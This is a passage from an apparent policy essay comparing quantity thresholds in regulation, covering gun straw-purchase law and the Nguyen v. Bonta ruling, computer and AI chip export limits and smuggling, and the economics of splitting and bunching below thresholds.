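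Dealers are supposed to refuse obvious straw buyers, but some have little interest in doing so. Koper cites research from 2003 suggesting that half of dealers in large cities might sell a handgun to someone who was buying it for another person. A corrupt dealer can do more damage than any single straw buyer. ATF's cases against dealers involved more than 350 guns each on average, and a dealer who sells off the books is unlikely to report those sales.

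Until 2022, no federal statute made straw purchasing a crime in itself. Prosecutors instead charged straw purchasers with lying on the federal form, which asks whether the person filling it out is the actual buyer. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold such a conviction of a former police officer who had bought a pistol for his uncle, although the uncle could lawfully have bought it himself. The dissenters thought the former officer's answer should not matter when the final owner was entitled to the gun.

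The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of June 2022 made it a separate offence to buy a gun for someone else while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that the other person is barred from owning one, plans to use it in a felony, or plans to pass it to someone who will. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the buyer knows or should know that the gun will be used in a serious crime. By June 2024 the Justice Department had charged more than 500 people with this offence or the companion offence of gun trafficking.

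The new offence would not cover the officer who bought for his uncle, because the uncle could legally own a gun and had no criminal plan. Prosecutors would still need the older law on false statements. Like the ban on structuring, the new offence applies to a single transaction of any size, but prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew. A purchase limit does not require that proof, but it also catches collectors who meant no harm.

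### Nguyen v. Bonta

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In 2022 the Supreme Court's decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* changed how judges apply it. A court now asks whether the amendment's text covers what the law restricts. If it does, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. Courts may no longer weigh a law's benefits against its burden, so findings such as Weil and Knox's count for little in court.

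Gun buyers, shops and campaign organisations challenged California's limit under this test. On 20 June 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled unanimously in *Nguyen v. Bonta* that the limit was unconstitutional on its face. California had passed it in 1999 to stop people from buying several handguns and handing them to someone who could not legally buy one.

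California first argued that the amendment guarantees a right to only one gun, and that the plaintiffs already had one. The court replied that the amendment protects "Arms", in the plural, and that the word covers more than guns, so the state's reading would give a person a right to only one weapon in total.

The state then argued that limiting how often people buy guns doesn't stop them from owning several. It relied on a Fifth Circuit decision that upheld a federal delay of up to ten days for background checks. The Ninth Circuit answered that those checks serve a separate, presumptively valid purpose, while under California's law "delay itself is the purpose". The judges doubted that anyone would let a government limit people to one protest or one worship service a month. They also asked what would prevent a limit of one gun every six months or every year, and California's lawyer had no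 answer.

The comparison with protests is less convincing than the question about six months. California adopted its law because a buyer can pass a second gun to someone else, and a second protest in a month adds no special danger of that kind. The state would have more trouble defending the 30-day interval, because nothing about trafficking makes it the right one, whereas the 9 g limit on pseudoephedrine has at least some connection to a patient's dose.

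California argued that early lawmakers had no reason to limit bulk purchases, because craftsmen made guns slowly by hand and nobody could buy many at once. The court agreed that guns are now far easier to get, but found that arms trafficking was an old problem. Virginia banned sales of guns to Native Americans in 1619, and in the 1670s the colony complained that traders were still selling them in great quantities.

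California also cited a range of old laws as precedents. The judges found that most applied only to groups that legislators considered dangerous, such as drunk people, or only to certain weapons. Some Southern states taxed guns by number, but the taxes did not cap how many anyone could buy. The closest match, a colonial Virginia rule against carrying more than one gun near a Native town, did not restrict buying and seems to have lasted only a few years. By the time of the founding, shops often sold pistols in pairs. The court concluded that the record did not contain even a "historical cousin" of the California law.

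The opinion treats reporting requirements much more leniently than purchase limits. Illinois made dealers keep registers of handgun sales from 1881, and Congress did the same for the District of Columbia in 1892. The judges rejected these laws as precedents for California's purchase limit because keeping a register does not burden the buyer. Judge Owens added in a short concurrence that the ruling does not address other ways of restricting bulk and straw purchases, and that American tradition may support such restrictions.

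An article in the Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper, argued against the limit on the grounds that California already registers every gun sale, so a trafficker who bought three guns in June to sell to criminals in July would be "amazingly foolish". That argument is stronger in California than in Virginia, which has no comparable register. But a buyer whom police trace through the register can claim that the gun was lost or stolen. The UC Davis study found that guns reported lost were three times as likely to be used in crimes, and stolen guns nearly nine times as likely.

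The limit might have failed under the older test as well. In 2015, when courts still weighed evidence about benefits, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the District of Columbia's rule that a resident could register only one pistol in 30 days. The judges saw no reason to think that a trafficker would bring fewer guns into the city because he could not register them there. That reasoning applies less well to Virginia's limit, which restricted purchases where traffickers got their guns.

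### The courts since Nguyen

California did not ask a larger panel of the court for a rehearing, and the ruling took effect on 14 August 2025, according to Firearms Policy Coalition (2025), one of the groups that brought the case. State legislators were already working on a bill to allow three guns a month. The decision binds only the western states, so the laws in Maryland, Virginia and New Jersey remain in place.

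New York City's limit of one handgun every 90 days has survived so far. In January 2026, the federal appeals court for New York turned away a gun dealer's challenge to it in *Knight v. City of New York*. The legal blog post *Gun dealer has standing to challenge City's "brick and mortar" requirement* (2026) explains that the dealer had not named any customer who wanted to buy more often than the limit allowed, so he could not show that it harmed him.

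The same court addressed the merits in November 2026, in *Mills v. New York City*, after a lower court had dismissed the residents' challenge. Bloomberg Law's *Second Circuit Questions Rejection of NYC Handgun Challenge* (2025) reports that at the hearing a year earlier, Judge Michael Park summed up the lower court's reasoning as "you can defend yourself with one gun" and doubted that this followed *Bruen*.

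The appeal court revived the case. According to Charles (2026), in *The City That Loves Violating Gun Rights*, it held that the amendment's text covers the 90-day rule because the rule always makes a licensed person wait to acquire another handgun. The judges did not strike down the rule. The city, which says the rule deters straw purchases, must now defend it with historical evidence in the lower court, as California failed to do.

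In New Jersey, gun owners, the Firearms Policy Coalition and the National Rifle Association are challenging the state's limit in *Struck v. Davenport*. In September 2026 they asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Their motion relies heavily on *Nguyen*, according to Knighton's *FPC Asks for Summary Judgement* (2026). The state filed its own request for judgment in October. The Firearms Policy Coalition's running list of court papers, *Struck v. Davenport*, shows that the plaintiffs filed their final briefs on 23 November and lists no ruling.

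## Computers: export thresholds from supercomputers to AI chips

The federal report on bulk handgun sales covers only what one dealer sells. The first American thresholds for computers were even narrower, because they applied to each machine separately. In the 1990s a company needed a licence to sell China or Russia a computer above a set speed, but it did not matter how many slower machines the same buyer ordered, so buyers could link slower machines together. Some recent rules for AI chips add up what a buyer or a country receives, though the most detailed of them never took effect.

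### Licences by speed

The United States restricted computer exports because engineers use fast machines to design weapons, break codes and track submarines. Officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from its design. The controls were fairly simple before the 1990s, when only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress).

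In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No licence needed |
| 2 | Latin America, South Africa, much of South-East Asia | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya | Exports essentially banned |

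The thresholds followed *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). They looked for a range of speeds within which a threshold could be useful. The bottom of the range was the speed below which nobody could control sales, because many firms made such computers in large numbers and sold them through many channels. The top was the lowest speed above that level at which an important military task became possible. A threshold below the range would burden exporters without stopping anyone from getting the computers, and one above it would release computers of military importance.

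In mid-1995 they put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Some weapons research needed about 7,000, and tasks such as detailed weather forecasting for military operations needed about 10,000. The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was therefore at the top of the range.

Goodman and colleagues expected that range to disappear soon. They projected that the uncontrollable level would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Freely available computers would soon be fast enough for the first group of tasks, and then for the second. The study therefore recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year.

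Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They struggled to find extremely important tasks that a hostile country would probably pursue but could not do well without a computer whose sale officials could still control.

### A thousandfold increase

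The table shows the speed above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence.

| Announced | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported seven revisions to the computer export threshold since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise over eight years, a doubling about every ten months. The sixteen-chip threshold in the draft AI treaty would have to fall instead.

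Officials set the threshold just above what they expected manufacturers to sell in bulk. In August 2000 they forecast that computers with eight ordinary processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early the next year, so they chose 28,000. They raised the threshold to 190,000 because they expected ten companies to soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for it. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it and had not formally studied foreign supply.

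Congress required the president to justify each increase by reporting on foreign supply, all the military uses of the newly released computers, and the effect on national security. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses. The 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). By then, the government was largely considering what the industry was about to sell rather than what the computers could do for an adversary.

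### Computers that reached weapons laboratories

The distinction between civilian and military buyers was hard to enforce. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The United States wanted them back, but after two years of talks Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre that opened in the same town in October 1999.

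In a second case, in 1997, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems sold a computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army, but the computer was back in the United States by November of that year. Until 1998, China did not allow American officials to check how buyers were using exported computers. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 checks were overdue, some of them on computers that had since fallen below the licensing threshold. By then the administration had dropped the separate limits for military and civilian buyers.

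### Clusters

Licensing individual machines worked only if buyers could not build a fast computer from slower ones. By 1999 laboratories were building clusters from ordinary parts with a combined rating of about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded in 2000 that controls on individual machines were "ineffective", because such clusters could exceed the threshold at the time, 28,000 MTOPS. Three of the eight-processor computers that officials expected in early 2001 would have a combined rating of 78,000 MTOPS, and none of them would need a licence.

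Goodman and colleagues gave networked computers little weight in their estimates, but they warned that no single measure could easily classify such systems and asked for a separate study. In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives reported that Chinese buyers were already linking slower computers together, and it recommended a law requiring tests of whether computers proposed for export could be used in clusters. By 2000 a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, was also running a cluster.

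US agencies disagreed about how well clusters could substitute for high performance computers. Staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people all over the world could build a cluster but that running one was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single high performance computer. The State Department, by contrast, thought that clustering had made the controls unworkable.

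GAO's position shifted somewhat in 2002, when it criticised the increase to 190,000 MTOPS partly because the change would let some countries buy computers they had struggled to build. Both reports can be right, because a cluster's theoretical speed is the sum of its computers' speeds but its useful output depends on the task. A task that divides into independent pieces runs well on a cluster, while one whose parts constantly exchange results loses time over a slow network. Clusters therefore made the threshold ineffective for some military work and only weakened it for the rest.

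Experts suggested other measures, such as counting processors or restricting sales of the fast network equipment that connects computers. Industry representatives thought only some of the most advanced equipment was controllable, and critics pointed out that foreign firms sold the rest cheaply.

### The change of measure in 2006

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to replace MTOPS with a new measure. The United States adopted it on 24 April 2006 in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

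The formula multiplies a computer's peak rate of high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second, by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, or by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the threshold was 0.75. A computer with a peak rate of 2 trillion operations a second would have scored 1.8 and needed a licence if it used vector processors, but would have scored 0.6 and needed none if it used other processors.

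The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the old formula had treated cheap mass-market computers the same as specialised ones, which mattered more to national security. It also acknowledged that Chinese clusters of ordinary computers already ranked among the world's 500 fastest systems. Under the formula's technical note, exporters do not add together processors joined only by a local area network. The new rule therefore focused on specialised machines that few firms could make and largely gave up on controlling clusters.

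### Thresholds for each AI chip

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links, and sold them to China lawfully until the United States tightened the rule a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Each chip complied with the threshold, and no rule limited how many one firm could buy.

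The revised rules rely mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Because TPP is a single number, officials can add it up across different types of chips, as they can with H100-equivalents.

### The Diffusion Rule

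In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Buyers based in the United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargo could expect refusal. Most other countries would have had quantity limits.

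| Limit | TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a licence, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved data centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

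The licence-free allowance had a much stricter aggregation rule than the old computer thresholds. It counted everything a buyer received from all exporters, through any number of middlemen, and treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. Exporters had to obtain a signed statement from the buyer and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipment. They also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

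Buyers could still split their purchases. The limit restarted each January, so a firm could take 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. Exporters would also have had no shared system, like the pharmacies' electronic log, to block a sale that exceeded the limit. A firm could order 1,000 chips from each of two exporters, sign both statements before either shipment arrived, and truthfully say each time that it had not yet received its full allowance. The second shipment would break the limit, but BIS would find out only by adding up the paperwork, possibly after the chips had arrived.

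A more serious gap was that the rules did not limit how many companies could buy chips without a licence. Only chips that BIS had licensed counted towards a country's total. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy paper, criticised the lack of any country-wide limit on licence-free purchases, which it valued at $42.5 million a year for each firm. Thirty companies with different owners could together import 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's whole three-year allocation. These companies might be genuine start-ups or straw buyers for one customer.

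The allowance was also large by the standards of the draft AI treaty. If each H100 performed about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second in practice, 1,700 of them would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. BIS was trying to stop large-scale stockpiling and smuggling, so it could leave alone firms that the treaty would put under inspection.

Approved companies had to report their chips to BIS every six months. Chips that they lost, damaged, moved or resold no longer counted towards their allocation. This let companies replace broken hardware, but they could also falsely report chips as lost and import more.

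The largest cloud companies could obtain a worldwide approval that limited the share of their AI computing power they could place abroad. A company from one of the favoured countries could place no more than 25% outside that group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. Because the limits were percentages, the amount allowed would have grown with the company, and BIS would not have had to keep raising them as it had with MTOPS.

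On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. As a result, nobody knows how well the limits would have worked. Nvidia and several governments had opposed them.

### Half of American sales

On 13 January 2026 BIS agreed to consider applications to sell China some chips it had previously refused, mainly Nvidia's H200. The rule covers chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A seller's exports of each model to China may not exceed 50% of the number it has sold for use in the United States since the model's launch.

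Nvidia can thus sell one H200 to China for every two it sells to American users. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. That would allow it to sell 850,000 to China. Including the AMD chip that also qualified for the government's 25% charge raises the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents.

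An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so under the cap China could buy about 18 times as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a country such as India for three years, not counting purchases by approved companies. CNAS calculates that this is more than twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* puts it at about two years of Chinese production. Both estimates depend on uncertain figures for Huawei's output, but the cap is large under either one.

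The cap also rises over time. IAPS expected it to grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, then level off as American customers moved to newer models. The 50% figure ties China's purchases to a chip's past sales in the American market, so a popular chip gets a larger allowance. It does not reflect military need or the computing power that a dangerous project would require.

Both institutes doubt that the US government can enforce the conditions attached to these sales. Sellers must certify that exports to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, but BIS cannot see the factories' order books. Chinese buyers must screen their customers and keep the military from using the chips, even remotely. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Chinese cloud companies to report customers against Beijing's wishes, especially since Chinese law requires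 them to help the security services. IAPS adds that a buyer with hundreds of thousands of chips may not need any more, so the threat to stop further sales would have little force. The United States had a similar problem with Iran once it had reimposed sanctions.

The numerical cap looks easier to enforce than the other conditions. Only a couple of companies sell the chips, each export needs a licence, and BIS can compare the seller's figures with its own records. BIS would have more trouble checking how many chips American customers use in the United States, because a cloud company can buy them there and install them abroad. The administration can also change the rule or approve sales above the cap at any time.

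At first, China's restrictions were tighter. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary.

### Proposed tiers by size of order

Reporters learned in March 2026 of a draft American export rule that would have applied worldwide and set stricter requirements for larger purchases. The government never published the draft, so its numbers come from press accounts, which Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) summarises. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, would have had a simplified process. Larger buyers would have needed advance approval and might have had to accept inspections. Above 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would also have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would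 have had to invest in American AI.

Without an aggregation rule, a company that wanted 2,700 chips could have placed three orders of 900. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, after a White House official said that it did not reflect President Trump's position on export controls.

### Smuggling through intermediaries

The largest known evasion involved Huawei, which the United States had blacklisted. According to CNAS, Huawei probably used a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo as a front to order nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Researchers discovered this in late 2024, after most of the chips had left the factory. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, but Huawei kept the chips.

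In other cases, chips reached China before investigators caught the people involved. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with buying chips through a company that claimed to deal in property. Prosecutors said 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips had reached China in two shipments, and that agents had stopped two more shipments containing newer chips.

The next month, prosecutors in Texas announced that businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The two had falsified shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash from the wider network.

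Larger cases reached the courts without settling how many chips had got through. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for lying to suppliers about who would use some servers. Its law minister said the servers were worth $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They alleged that the group set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. If so, the group deceived inspectors who counted machines without checking whether they worked.

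A report from the Center for a New American Security, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts successful smuggling directly, so the estimates rely on press reports and resellers' claims. The middle estimate is about a sixth of the number of H200s that China could buy under the 2026 cap. Legal sales on that scale would add more computing power than a year of smuggling.

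Exports of such chips to China needed a licence in any amount, so none of these schemes relied on staying under a quantity threshold. The smugglers instead bought through countries where purchases were easier and used buyers who hid the final customer. The Diffusion Rule's country limits would have capped the number of licensed chips each of those countries could import, much as Virginia's purchase limit capped the number of guns traffickers could buy in its shops. The country limits would not have affected the licence-free purchases, which suited smugglers who could set up many small companies.

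### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them from a foreign data centre. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (May 2023) pointed out that American export controls did not cover cloud computing. The chips stay abroad, so customs officers have nothing to inspect, and a limit on chips entering China does not cap the computing power available to Chinese companies.

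The Diffusion Rule would have dealt with part of this by forbidding approved companies to train the most advanced models for customers outside the favoured countries. After its withdrawal, Chinese laboratories kept renting Nvidia chips abroad. A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced AI chips if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

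The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect, but remote access evidently matters to Chinese developers. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Enforcement will depend on whether officials add up a customer's rentals across data centres. If they judge each data centre separately, a laboratory could get around the rule by renting a modest amount from each of several. Adding up the rentals would require data centres in different countries to identify the same customer, even when it rents through subsidiaries or resellers.

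## What made the thresholds hold or leak

The table compares the seven kinds of threshold. Most ways around them rely on amounts that nobody adds to the total, such as purchases from a second seller or by a second person.

| Good | Basis of the number | Who counts | What they add together | Is splitting itself an offence? | Rule below the line | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Rough amount for a first bomb | The state, with inspectors checking | Material at one facility; now also routes across the whole state | No | Any diversion to weapons breaks the treaty | Hiding a loss in measurement error, or using undeclared sites |
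| Radioactive sources | Activity that could injure a person | The licensee; a national system for larger sources | Everything behind one barrier, weighted by danger | No | Licence with its own cap | Forged licence, or small orders from several sellers |
| Chemicals | Amounts that would matter to an army | The plant's owner, through its government | One site's output or use in a year | No | Any amount for a weapon is a crime | Buying instead of making, or not declaring |
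| Pseudoephedrine | A patient's dose | The pharmacist, usually with a shared log | One person's purchases, by day and by 30 days | No | Any amount for making drugs is a crime | Several people buying for one producer |
| Cash | A round figure from 1972 | The bank | One person's cash at one bank in one day | Yes, if the aim is to avoid a report | Reports on suspicious customers | Several banks, days or couriers |
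| Handguns | A convenient number of guns or days | The dealer; in some states, the government | One dealer's sales over five business days, or all dealers' sales over 30 days | Usually not | Background checks and a ban on some straw purchases | Straw buyers and private sales |
| Computers and AI chips | Mostly what makers were about to sell | The exporter and the Commerce Department | Usually nothing beyond one machine or chip | No | Limits on blacklisted buyers | Clusters, middlemen and renting abroad |

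### Three meanings of success

Saying a threshold works can mean that people obey it, that officials notice when someone breaks it, or that the harm it is meant to prevent becomes rarer. Any of these can happen without the others. Inspectors noticed at once when Iran broke its 300 kg uranium cap, but the stock kept growing. Nvidia obeyed the 2022 chip limits when it sold the H800 to China, but DeepSeek still got enough H800s to train a large model.

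Colombia offers a cleaner example, because its government publishes detailed records of what public bodies buy. The law bans direct awards, which are contracts given without competition, in the four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, found that public bodies obeyed the ban almost completely, with direct awards falling by 95%. But these awards had risen by 209% in the two weeks before the ban, and the study could not distinguish the net change over the whole election cycle from zero.

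Whether a threshold worked also depends on which harm its supporters wanted to reduce. Limits on cold medicine helped close home methamphetamine labs, which protected children who lived near them, but had no measurable effect on the drug's price.

Counts of violations are ambiguous too. A hundred detected breaches could mean that officials noticed 80% of 125 breaches or 5% of 2,000. Opponents of stricter checks on smaller radioactive sources relied on a low count of incidents, which is ambiguous in the same way.

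Compliance is usually the easiest of the three to measure. The Treasury knows how many cash reports banks file, but more than fifty years after the rule began, it doesn't know how much money laundering the reports prevent. Cash reports make up about 75% of what financial institutions file under the Bank Secrecy Act, yet GAO found that FinCEN had no goals or measures specific to them. FinCEN measured how useful its filings were to the police overall, but relied on surveys that GAO had found unreliable. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) called more generally for better information on how effective federal efforts are.

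### What the number rests on

A physical minimum is valuable mainly because it makes small amounts less dangerous. Fennell (2019), in *Slices and Lumps*, gives a bridge as an example of what economists call a "lumpy" good, because half a bridge is useless. Plutonium for a bomb is similar, so officials can worry less about holdings well below the minimum, provided nobody can combine them. Cold medicine isn't lumpy in this way. A few boxes make a small batch of methamphetamine, so some harm gets through even if everyone obeys the limit.

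A physical basis also lets officials explain why they chose a particular number. Critics of the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium accept that a bomb needs some minimum amount but dispute how much. California's lawyer, by contrast, could not explain to the judges what would stop the state from tightening its limit from one gun a month to one every six months. Export officials originally based computer thresholds partly on what weapons research required, but later largely followed the industry's sales forecasts.

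A well-founded threshold may still be hard to apply. At a large reprocessing plant, the ordinary error in measuring plutonium is many times the amount inspectors want to detect. A pharmacist, by contrast, can apply the 3.6 g daily limit on pseudoephedrine sales exactly by reading the label on the box.

*Sizing Up Categories* (Fennell 2021), an article on how law sorts things into classes, points out that any sharp cutoff on a continuous scale will be arbitrary, while a vaguer one may encourage people to game it. The $10,000 figure in the cash rules is arbitrary, but everyone can apply it. The rules' test of whether two companies with one owner are separate is vaguer, and the owner can influence the answer. Being arbitrary is therefore a weaker objection to a threshold than it first appears, except in court, where somebody may have to justify the number.

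### Who counts, and whether anyone adds up the counts

Rules are easier to enforce where few people make or hold the goods. Closing two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995 disrupted the drug market more than later limits on millions of shoppers did, but the effect was brief. But when there are few holders, they can also have more influence over the regulator. Iran could use its growing stockpile to press for relief from sanctions, and computer makers supplied the forecasts that officials used to set higher export thresholds.

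Thresholds hold even better if someone other than the holder also counts the stock. The owners of the Texas fertiliser depot that exploded in 2013 had declared its ammonium nitrate to the state health department but not to the Department of Homeland Security. Nobody compared the state's records with the federal list, which would have exposed the omission.

A seller can enforce a limit on a buyer's total only if it knows about the buyer's other purchases. FinCEN's rules deal with this within a single company. In one ruling, two agents of the same licensed business had each handled one cash transaction without knowing about the other's. The business knew about both and had to report the total. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* (2014), a bank's record-keeping centres count as part of the bank wherever they are, so a bank cannot avoid the duty to report by keeping its branches'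 records at a separate site.

The shared log for cold medicine adds up a customer's purchases across pharmacies while the customer waits, but nobody adds up a customer's cash transactions across banks. This is the clearest structural difference between the two systems. A buyer who wants more cold medicine than the limit allows therefore has to find another person or a false identity instead of another shop.

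Pooling records in one place also creates risks. Congress has forbidden a central register of gun sales for fear that a government could use it to confiscate guns, and in 2024 a hacker broke into the US register of dangerous chemicals.

### Rules below the line

In several of the seven cases, a small amount can still be illegal if its holder has a criminal purpose. These bans make it easier to punish people after police have found them, but do much less to help police find them, because amounts below the threshold usually aren't reported.

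A French wealth tax reform gives some idea of how much that information matters. It reduced the details that taxpayers had to report if their wealth was below a certain level. They still owed the tax, but the wealth they reported fell sharply (Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues, 2024, *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities*). Arms traffickers may respond differently, and some of the fall may reflect honest carelessness. Still, the result suggests that compliance with a legal duty falls quickly when the authorities collect less evidence about it.

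The ban on structuring goes further than a ban on criminal purpose, since it applies even when the money is lawful. It also adapts when the threshold changes, because the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers reports required by special Treasury orders, such as those that temporarily lowered the cash threshold near the Mexican border. Prosecutors would probably find it harder to prove that a customer knew about a temporary $1,000 threshold than about one that has stood at $10,000 since 1972. Federal investigators similarly told GAO that raising the threshold could make it harder to show that a suspect knew what it was.

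Fennell also suggests discouraging people from manipulating a category by attaching offsetting consequences to it. For example, insurance against one risk attracts the people most exposed to it, but a policy covering two risks has less of this problem if people who face more of one face less of the other. The cash rules have a weak version of this offset, because splitting deposits to avoid the ordinary report makes a suspicious activity report more likely. Federal gun reports have no similar offset.

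### Substitutes and numbers that drift

Regulators can limit substitutes together if they can measure them on one scale, as American rules for nuclear and radioactive materials do. The rules for cold medicine could not count the chemicals that Mexican producers switched to, because those chemicals never passed through a pharmacy. In the Colombian study, small purchases under a simplified procedure rose by 18% during the ban on direct awards, so officials had moved some spending to a procedure the ban still allowed.

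A fixed number can become stricter or looser without anyone deciding that it should. Inflation made the cash threshold about seven times stricter in real terms. New recipes for methamphetamine loosened the limit on cold medicine, because small batches made the same 9 g more useful. Officials adjusted the computer threshold repeatedly, raising it nearly a thousandfold in eight years, but they had no agreed measure of what a hostile state could do with a computer of a given speed.

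Inflation is easier to correct for. Colombia sets its purchasing thresholds as multiples of the minimum wage, so they rise every January without a new law. Chile sets its thresholds in a tax unit that it adjusts each month. Regulators have no comparable official index for how much less of a chemical, or how much less computing power, a skilled person needs this year than last.

### Why people gather just below a line

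In economics, a "notch" is a point where a tax or other burden jumps. *Buenas Notches* (Slemrod 2013) distinguishes it from a "kink", where only the rate changes. An income tax that charges 30% instead of 20% on earnings above some level has a kink there. If crossing that level also triggered a fixed $500 charge, it would be a notch, and someone who earned a dollar over it would be worse off than someone who earned exactly that amount. Most quantity thresholds are notches, because one more gram or gun can trigger a form, an inspection or a refusal.

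Suppose the painter from the first section would have to spend $50 a year in time and fees to register her solvent, and each litre above the 100-litre threshold is worth $5 a year to her. If she wants 106 litres, she will give up six of them, worth $30, rather than register. If she wants 115, she will register, because the extra fifteen litres are worth $75 to her. At 110, the two choices cost the same. If every painter faces the same costs, an inspector who could see all their holdings would find a cluster at exactly 100 litres, which economists call "bunching", and a gap between 100 and 110.

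The painter may also be able to keep the full quantity by splitting it. Let C be the cost of crossing the line, s the cost of each extra place to keep the solvent, and n the number of places she needs. She saves money by splitting when

(n − 1) × s < C

If a shed costs $15 a year, splitting 300 litres takes two extra sheds, which cost $30, so she splits. Splitting 500 litres takes four extra sheds, which cost $60, so she registers. If splitting were an offence with a 1% chance of a $3,000 fine, it would cost her another $30 on average, and she would register the 300 litres too.

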